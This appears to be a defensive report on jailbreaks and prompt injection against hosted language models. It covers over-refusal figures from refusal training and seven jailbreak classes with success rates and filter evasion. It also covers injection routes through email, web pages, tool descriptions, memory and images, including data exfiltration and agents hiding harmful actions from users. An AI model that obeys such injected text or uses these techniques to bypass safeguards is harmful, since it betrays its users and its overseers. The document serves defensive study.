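# Defending hosted language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks

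## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hosted models

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a language model to give help its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the person or company it serves. Both attacks usually consist of ordinary writing, and neither requires breaking into a computer. Prompt injection ranks first on the 2026 list of security risks in language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community body, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

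Many organisations that face these attacks use hosted models, which run on systems controlled by someone else. Several firms may handle the text an organisation sends before an answer comes back.

### What a model reads

A large language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the sequence so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. This sequence, called the context, holds the conversation so far, any documents that software has fetched and the results of earlier actions. The model has no other memory of the exchange, so the application (or the provider on its behalf) supplies the whole context again at every turn.

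The context usually begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives the model before the user's message. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt includes an instruction to be concise. When a user asks about a company's results, software retrieves the company's announcements from a database and adds them to the context with the question, and the model answers from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the system prompt, the question and the announcements as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between instructions and material to work on.

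A model's refusals depend largely on its training. NIST illustrates the usual stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of raw, mostly low-quality internet text. The developer then trains it to imitate a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. Developers use these later stages to make the model helpful and to teach it to decline harmful requests. Refusing is therefore a learned tendency added to a model that already has abilities from pre-training, and NIST warns that attackers may try to "recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities".

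An agent is a model that acts through tools that let it send email, browse or run code. The model produces only text. To search a mailbox, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and the search terms, and the application's software carries out the search. The results are added to the context, the model uses them to produce its next output, and the loop continues until the task is done. An error that would only produce a bad answer in a chatbot can cause an agent to send a message or delete a file before anyone has read the output.

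### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a formal definition. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that a safety-trained model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T* to disguise it, submits *T(P)*, and receives the response *R = M(T(P))*. The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares *R* with the original request rather than the disguised one, because the disguise may hide the intent.

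A jailbreak breaks the provider's rules, and the harm mostly falls on people outside the conversation. In March 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that the usual damage was a screenshot that embarrassed the provider. The theoretical worst case was real help with a crime, which he had not heard of happening. Models have become far more capable since then, so his assessment is less reassuring now.

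Prompt injection involves different parties from jailbreaking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter is the user and has done nothing wrong, the candidate has no access to the system, and no safety rule forbids recommending someone for an interview. The candidate has overridden the recruiter's control over the system, harming the recruiter and the other applicants.

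NIST distinguishes the two situations by what the attacker needs. A jailbreaker needs query access, the ability to submit inputs to the model. The candidate needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change a document, web page or other source that the model will read later. An email address is enough to reach an email assistant this way, so there are very many possible attackers.

The damage from a prompt injection depends on the application. If someone hijacks a translation app that has no access to private data or tools, the result is a silly translation. Willison's standard example of a dangerous target is a personal assistant that can search and send a user's email. A stranger emails the user a message asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address, and the assistant does so. In an October 2025 post that Willison quotes, Dane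 Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described attackers' possible aims as ranging from biasing an agent's opinion while it shops to making it leak private email or login credentials.

This difference matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a weapon recipe and still pass the request for the sales figures. The user could legitimately have typed the second request in the same words, and it is an attack only because a stranger wrote it.

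### The names, and where the two attacks overlap

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had posted examples using OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain instructions meant to trick it.

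Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness in websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as a command, such as an order to delete a table. Developers building on GPT-3 similarly wrote a fixed instruction and pasted the user's text after it. Willison has since counted an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. David C accepts that the two attacks look alike at first but considers the comparison dangerous, because programmers have a dependable fix for SQL injection and may never have one for prompt injection.

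In those early cases the attacker was the person typing, a form now called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which someone else plants instructions in content that the application retrieves for the model, such as a web page, email or tool result. They named this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and their own test applications. Their attacks could make an assistant act against a user who had only asked a question.

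Direct prompt injection is the form that overlaps with jailbreaking. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to repeat its own instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president. This was direct prompt injection because the bot's own users overrode the start-up's instructions. If the model's safety rules also forbade threats, the message that produced the threat was a jailbreak too.

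Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap more when an application keeps its safety rules in the system prompt, as Willison points out. When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to its image generator, DALL-E 3, the system prompt listed restrictions on what the images could show. Anyone who overrides such a prompt also overrides its safety rules. A technique developed for jailbreaks can also defeat the language models that some prompt injection defences use to look for attacks.

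An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01*, the prompt injection entry on its risk list, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. By 2025, SC Media reported, OWASP had widened its description and distinguished more clearly between the direct and indirect forms. NIST treats a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output.

Using "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely can distort measurements. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) ran 94 prompt-injection scenarios and 73 jailbreak scenarios against ten small models. They scored both sets with one test, based mainly on whether the response complied with an attempt to bypass safety restrictions. That test works well for jailbreaks but poorly for the doctored CV, because a recommendation to interview someone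 is harmless text. A recruiter could not tell from the score whether candidates can rig the shortlist.

### Four ways to run a model

NIST observes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. This division of labour leads to four arrangements for a company that wants to use a language model.

The company can run the model itself, which is called self-hosting. It needs suitable machines and, unless it trains its own model, usually an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. Jaiswal and colleagues note that running a model locally gives the user full control, but that no central service then monitors for attacks or patches weaknesses quickly. Using rented servers still counts as self-hosting if the company, rather than the servers' owner, controls the system on which the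 model runs.

Alternatively, the company can send its requests to the model's developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way. The customer sends and receives text, and the parameters stay with the developer. An attacker using the same API has what Xu and colleagues call black-box access and can only submit inputs and study the responses. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also examine its internals.

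A cloud company may sell the same model, as Amazon's Bedrock service does with Anthropic's Claude models. The customer then has an account with the cloud company and pays it, although another firm trained the model. Cloud companies also host open-weight models. Anyone could download these, but they are still hosted models for customers who rent access, because the cloud company runs the copy in use.

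Finally, the company can buy a product built on a model. This may be a finished application, such as an email assistant or a search chatbot, whose vendor writes the system prompt and usually chooses the model. Or it may be a router, which passes requests from an application to one or more model providers and returns the answers. Developers use routers to reach many models through one account.

The last three arrangements all place the model outside the customer's own infrastructure, and they can be combined. For example, an application may send a request to a router, which forwards it to a cloud company that runs a developer's model. Each layer adds a party that may be able to read, store or filter the text, which is a large part of how hosting changes the risk.

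### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to find the latest message containing a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to the employee's partner. The assistant is a finished application from a software vendor. The vendor reaches its model through a router and a cloud company, and a separate mail provider stores the employee's messages.

The vendor's server receives the request first. It assembles a context from its own system prompt, descriptions of the available tools (one to search mail, one to send it) and the employee's sentence, and sends it to the router. The router selects a provider and passes the context to the cloud company, whose machines check the account, convert the text into tokens and run the model. The model responds with a tool call to search for messages about travel. The tool call goes back through the cloud company and the router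 to the vendor, whose software runs the search at the mail provider.

The mail provider returns, say, five messages, all written by other people. The vendor adds them to the context and sends the enlarged context back along the same route. An indirect prompt injection would enter at this step, in the text of one of the messages, even though the employee's request was innocent. A jailbreak would have been in the employee's request itself.

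If nobody has tampered with the messages, the model finds the flight number and produces a second tool call, this time to send an email. The vendor's software sends the email through the mail provider, perhaps after asking the employee to confirm. It then adds a note to the context that the email has been sent and calls the model again to write the short confirmation that the employee reads. A single request has taken three passes through the model, and the five messages have been sent to the cloud company twice. The model's developer may not have handled any of this data, though it is perhaps the only company in the chain whose name the employee would recognise.

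The vendor, the router and the cloud company can each add a filter. A filter is a component, separate from the model's own answer, that checks inputs or outputs and can block, change or escalate them. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or exchanges that a filter wrongly flags. Xu and colleagues caution that an attack with a high success rate may still work inconsistently from run to run. A low success rate doesn't by itself make a filter good. A filter that blocked every incoming email would stop every injection sent by email, but it would also keep the partner from getting the flight number.

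## The main classes of jailbreak

Safety training must make the model refuse forbidden requests however they are worded, in any language or format it can read, because an attacker needs only one wording that the training missed. Developers cannot list all the wordings in advance, so they train the model on a sample and rely on it to refuse similar requests outside that sample.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

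*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early explanation that researchers still cite, identifies two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because a developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which those aims conflict. For example, an instruction about the form of an answer may be harmless in itself but leave no natural place for a refusal. Generalisation is mismatched because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it has never learned to refuse.

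Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 drawn from the developers' safety testing. The researchers argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objectives and a more capable model understands more formats that safety training may not have covered.

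Later results are more favorable to safety training than that argument might suggest. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models and found an average success rate of 59% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 17% on its later o1-mini and 23% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suspect that much of the improvement comes from models reasoning about safety rules before they answer. However, one attack succeeded 69% of the time on o1-mini and 80% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

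Part of the remaining weakness may be that refusal training has little effect beyond the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, enough to start a refusal. If the answer begins differently, the rest tends to follow much as it would have without the safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models and proposes a way to move the safety decision away from those opening tokens.

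Training a model to refuse more widely can make it refuse innocent prompts too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse one harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts, especially those it treats as similar during training. The model therefore learns to refuse new wordings of the harmful request, but also some innocent prompts, whose refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. As a result, the model may refuse a nurse's question about overdoses and still comply with a well-disguised attack.

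OpenAI has partly changed its approach for this reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 Thinking to produce safe answers, whereas it had trained the model's predecessor, o3, to refuse unsafe requests. GPT-5 Thinking therefore depends less on recognising a bad request, but its answers still have to be safe however the request is worded.

### Seven classes of attack

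Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven classes by their main mechanism. They attacked the ten models, which came out between 2023 and 2025, and also tested defences on two small open-weight models. One defence, Meta's guard model Llama Guard, screened prompts before they reached the model. The table gives the range across the attacks tested in each class, although three classes have only one attack each. The last column follows from how the attacks work.

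| Class | Access needed | Average success on ten models | Successes removed by Llama Guard | Best place for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by exposed signals | Model internals, token probabilities or a stand-in model | 58% | 99–100% | Input |
| Surface changes to text | Queries | 18–42% | 95–100% | Input |
| Mutated templates | Queries | 52% | 96–98% | Input |
| Model-specific weaknesses | Queries | 27–30% | 22–90% | Whole exchange |
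| Persuasive framing | Queries | 26–67% | 27–96% | Output |
| Written by another model | Queries and a second model | 40–50% | 0–31% | Output |
| Multi-turn pressure | Queries over a conversation | 61% | 21–52% | Whole conversation |

None of the ten is a current leading model, so the differences between classes are more informative than the absolute levels. An input filter does best when the prompt looks strange or familiar, and much worse when it reads like ordinary writing.

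Attacks guided by exposed signals exploit the assumption that a failed attempt teaches the attacker little. A bare refusal reveals little, but an attacker who can read the probabilities behind it, or calculate how each change to the prompt would shift them, can measure how close the attempt came. Software can then adjust the prompt until the model complies. The search often leaves improbable strings of characters, which a filter can detect by measuring how unlikely the text is. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports that such filters, along with automatic rewording of the prompt, remain effective because optimising text takes a lot of computation and attackers struggle to adapt. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the search used about 444,000 tokens on average, compared with fewer than 900 for the attack that used the fewest. The computation required is only weak protection against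 a well-funded attacker.

The average for this class also combines very different results. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the models and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

In a surface-change jailbreak, the attacker reorders the text, inserts separators or alters the spacing so that the request keeps its meaning but no longer resembles the examples in safety training. Safeguards fail if they have learned to recognise harmful requests by their usual appearance rather than their meaning. An input filter can detect the odd formatting, and software can restore the text to a plain form before anything else processes it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-up steps of this kind.

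Mutated templates exploit the assumption that a published jailbreak is no longer a threat once it is blocked. The attacker starts from complete prompts that have worked before, generates many variants and keeps the ones that succeed. Because the variants resemble the originals, an input filter can look for them by comparing each new prompt with known attacks. Developers can also train models to resist an old family of prompts, though some have done so better than others. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the template attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 64% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

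Model-specific weaknesses are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. A model may understand a language or an encoding that its safety training barely covered, and an attacker who finds the gap can exploit it with ordinary queries. A filter may have the same gap. Llama Guard blocked 90% of the successful attempts at one cipher-based attack on the first of two small models but only 22% on the second. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that also reads the answer has a better chance of catching these attacks, because the model must understand the hidden request to respond to it.

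In persuasive framing, the attacker presents the request as part of a story, a professional duty or a routine task such as writing code. This exploits the model's training to be helpful and the assumption that a request's stated purpose is a fair guide to its real one. Of the 13 attacks Xu and colleagues tested, one of this kind had the highest average success rate, at 67%, but its results also varied the most when repeated on the same request. The prompt may look like one an innocent novelist or programmer would write, but the harmful content should still appear in the answer, so an output filter is better placed to catch it.

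An attacker can automate this work with a second model that receives each refusal and writes a new prompt until one succeeds. Safeguards that rely on recognising familiar phrasing, or on attackers running out of ideas, do badly against this method. Llama Guard, checking only the input, stopped none of the successful attacks in this class on one of the two small models. The attacker wants the same information however the prompt is worded, which again favours a filter on the output.

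Multi-turn attacks gradually lead a conversation towards something the model would have refused at the start, though each message may be acceptable by itself. Xu and colleagues point out that most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges, so long conversations are less familiar to the model. Their multi-turn attack succeeded 53% of the time on o1-mini, where the signal-guided attack never worked. Only a filter that reads the whole conversation can detect where it is heading.

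Attackers can also target the filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attackers had evaded Anthropic's input filter by scattering a harmful request through harmless material. Others had evaded the output filter by getting the model to answer in substitute terms that looked harmless unless read with the question. The researchers responded by checking the answer together with its prompt, and this method became part of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's production jailbreak filter.

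### Sending queries and holding the weights

Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed require only the ability to query the model, which is normally the only access an attacker has to a hosted model. The provider decides what information to return and can filter both the model's inputs and its outputs.

Someone who holds the model's weights (its parameters) has none of these limits. They can calculate exactly how a change in the prompt affects the output, control how an answer begins, and run the model without any filter. They can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this safely in *The Jailbreak Tax* by training two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions about topics such as mathematics, then reversing the training with ordinary questions and answers. Qi and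 colleagues link the ease of such reversals to how shallow refusal training is, since only a small part of the model's behaviour has to change back.

An attacker who has a model's weights often doesn't need a clever prompt. How much this matters depends on how capable the models with available weights are. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

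Attackers can also use open-weight models to develop prompts that they then send to a hosted model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast episode, covers jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems. Xu and colleagues found that prompts from the signal-guided attack succeeded 43% of the time on models other than the one used to create them. All of their target models were fairly small, so the figure may be a poor guide to the best-defended services. They also found that some attacks worked better on the new model than on the original, probably because the prompts had been developed against a well-defended model and then used on a weaker one.

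### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. One bad answer may give an attacker only one fact, perhaps one that a search engine would also have found. A dangerous project raises many questions, some of which the attacker cannot foresee, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each will spend a lot of time and fail often. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, and its finder can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

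For this reason, some developers concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks and accept that narrower ones will occur. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that perfect resistance was probably impossible at present. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on its new model, Claude Fable 5, but the company expected someone eventually would.

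Outside testing also suggests that attacks take longer but still succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Protection also varies between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

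Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government faced the question of whether a jailbreak was narrow or universal. Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards and warned the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department still used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals.

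The controls were gone by early July. Anthropic then said that the industry lacked a consistent way to judge jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the draft scores a jailbreak on what capability it gives an attacker, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Universality counts towards the score, but a narrow jailbreak could still rate as serious if it unlocked one very dangerous ability.

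### What a jailbreak costs the attacker in capability

A jailbreak can get a model to comply but make its answers less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the jailbreak tax. If *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it agrees to answer, the tax is *(B − J) / B*. A tax of zero means the attacker gets the model's full ability.

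Measuring how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of a model's answers is hard with real weapons questions, because few people can grade the answers and nobody should publish them. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions on easily checked subjects, such as school mathematics, then applied eight known jailbreaks and marked the answers. One type of attack reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while others that got past the refusal about as often barely reduced it.

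In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. By the formula above, the attacker lost about 56% of the model's ability with the first attack and 34% with the second. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the answer, which gave the model extra work on top of solving the problem. The researchers were not reassured by these losses, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could devise one that reduced the model's ability less.

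Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the loss shrinks as models improve. The researchers, from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their performance on five biology and science benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models, but they tested an older and narrower set of models.

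Much of the difference comes from decoding, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. This supports Wei and colleagues' warning that greater ability can create new ways around safety training. The remaining loss was larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the loss averaged 40%, so a jailbroken model may still be noticeably worse at long tasks than at answering questions.

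The strongest attack in the study, an automated universal jailbreak, evaded Anthropic's deployed filter on nearly every attempt and reduced the most capable model's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

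## The main routes of prompt injection

Refusal training does little against prompt injection, because the injected request is often one the user could legitimately have made. To resist the attack, a model must consider who is making the request as well as what it asks for, and current models do this unreliably.

### How data becomes an instruction

In the earlier example, an employee asks an email assistant for a flight number. When the vendor's software adds the five retrieved messages to the context, it puts markers between the parts to show which came from the developer, the user or a tool. The markers are tokens too, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence of markers and text.

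The model learned in training that text after a user's marker usually calls for action and that text after a tool's marker usually doesn't. This is only a tendency, like refusal, and nothing outside the model enforces it. If one of the five messages contains a sentence that reads like a request, it also shifts the probabilities of what comes next, and the model may make a tool call that serves the sender. The vendor's software cannot determine which sentence led to the call, so it runs the call like any other.

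*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces the weakness to a lack of privilege separation. An ordinary program receives different inputs through separate interfaces, while an agent holds all its inputs in one context, even though they deserve different levels of trust. Researchers generally treat the system prompt and the user's message as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Documents that an application retrieves from its own database fall in between.

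A blanket rule against acting on retrieved text would break many useful tasks. An agent may need to follow a project's configuration file, or choose its next step based on what a tool returns. Wang and colleagues found that many defences did well in existing tests by suppressing such material, but failed at realistic tasks that depended on it. A useful agent therefore has to follow some of the instructions it finds in data and ignore others.

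### The confusable deputy

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database its command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never runs the text as a command. In the National Cyber Security Centre post, David C argues that this fix works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

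David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its greater authority. A stranger cannot read the employee's mailbox, for example, but may be able to get the email assistant to read it and pass on what it finds. Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably.

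On this view, an organisation should treat prompt injection as a permanent risk, reduce its likelihood and impact, and keep models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C fears that developers who expect a complete fix will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection.

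### Can training teach a model whom to obey?

Attempts to train models to rank instructions by source challenge David C's argument most directly. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. OpenAI's current version ranks system messages first, then the application developer's messages, then the user's, and tool results last.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) states the rule formally. Let *B* be the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C* the set that satisfies the next instruction down. If the two sets overlap, the model should choose from the overlap, *B ∩ C*. If they don't, it should ignore the lower instruction and choose from *B*. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it. Read literally, though, the rule would permit an injected instruction that doesn't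 conflict with any higher-ranking instruction, such as a request to send one extra email, so the developer also has to specify that text from tools carries no authority of its own.

OpenAI researchers used the rule to train GPT-5 Mini. A second model wrote low-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5 Mini break higher-ranking instructions, and revised them after each failed attempt. Short programs graded the responses. GPT-5 Mini resisted 44% of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed internal test of prompt injection before this training, and all of them afterwards.

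Human attackers succeeded more often than the attacks in the fixed test. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with bonuses for success, and let them refine each attempt. The tasks were simple conflicts, such as getting the model to reveal a password, and did not involve hijacking a working agent. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained model, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

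*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that attack success rates fell by up to 20 percentage points when models were trained to reason, before answering, about which instruction has priority. *RAISED* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open-weight model, already had low attack success rates on two standard tests of agents without any added defence. But a model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who can keep trying new ones.

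Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for the remaining failures. They trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it runs, to recognise the effect of each source marker. They used the same training text under every marker so that the probes could not rely on its wording. When they then placed text written in a user's style behind a tool's marker, the model's internal signals still mostly matched those for text from a user.

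This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models often resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, without reliably identifying where the text came from. That would explain how a model can score perfectly on a fixed test and still fail against attackers who vary their wording.

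These results support David C's practical advice more strongly than his prediction that the problem may never go away. Ranking by source makes attacks much harder, but they still succeed on one task in nine when an attacker tries fifty times, and a parameterised query doesn't fail this way. Future designs may do better. For example, Guo and colleagues mention a proposal by Wu and others to attach a learned signal of its source to every token. This would give the model more information than a marker at the start of a passage, though the model would still have to learn to act on it.

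### Who can write to the context

A user's own message can contain someone else's instructions. Microsoft (2026) found companies placing "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message. The message asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The harm in these cases was biased advice, some of it on health and finance. People can also paste in prompts they have found online, so anyone who can persuade a user to click a link or copy some text can use this route. Ranking instructions by source offers little protection, because the text arrives with the user's authority.

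*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 15,387 injections on public websites. Site operators had placed 78.4% of them, contributors such as people posting job advertisements 20.1%, and commenters and other users 1.4%. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so a person checking the page probably wouldn't notice them. An injected page may lead a search assistant to recommend a product, or an agent with access to money to make a payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

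Emails and documents give outsiders a way into more private systems. Anyone who knows an address can send an email, and job applicants, customers and suppliers routinely send files that an assistant may read. The assistant often also has access to the rest of the mailbox. Ye and colleagues cite research by Nassi and others in which an emailed invitation let an attacker find a person's location, steal data and turn on a boiler. The damage can also be hard to notice. In one test scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

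Tool results include text from whoever supplied the information. A shopping tool may return customers' reviews, and a coding agent may read comments, configuration files and proposed changes written by strangers. An injection in that text could lead the coding agent to add a backdoor to the program it is repairing.

Attackers can also inject prompts through tool descriptions. The model needs each tool's description in its context to know what the tool does, and the tool's maker writes that description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool presented as a source of random facts later changed its description, and the agent then used a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to an attacker. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so approval gave no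 protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools in public repositories in the first half of 2026.

Some assistants save facts and preferences and add them to the context of later conversations. An outsider can write to this memory through any of the other routes if the assistant saves what it has read. The injection then persists after the conversation ends. Microsoft gives the hypothetical case of a finance chief who clicks a summary button that plants a memory and, weeks later, asks for a comparison of cloud providers. The assistant recommends the company that planted the memory, and the finance chief has no reason to connect the two events. Many assistants let users inspect and delete saved memories, but users first have to suspect that something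 is wrong.

Images can contain instructions too. Wang and colleagues found three papers that hid instructions in visual material where people would not notice them. The risk is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, because everything on the screen enters the context, including advertisements and messages from strangers. Someone who buys an advertisement might influence an agent that is making a booking or approving a request. A filter that reads only text would miss an instruction inside a picture.

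Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested several of these routes in a public contest. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

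Those rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of what happens to ordinary users. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. The models are also no longer the latest, and most of them ran without extended reasoning. But successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so a success rate of 0.5% may not deter an attacker who can easily send thousands of emails.

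### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison calls the three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": the system must have access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025).

The email assistant meets all three conditions. The mailbox holds private data, strangers can put text in it, and the assistant can send messages. Without access to private data, a hijacked assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text from people the user trusts, an outsider cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, it may find the sales figures but cannot deliver them. Restrictions on agents can therefore prevent theft even when an injection gets past a filter, provided they actually remove one of the conditions.

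Preventing an assistant from sending data out takes more than disabling email. A web address can carry data, so a link in the assistant's answer may pass private information to the owner of the site it leads to. Willison had seen this kind of theft demonstrated in about a dozen products by June 2025.

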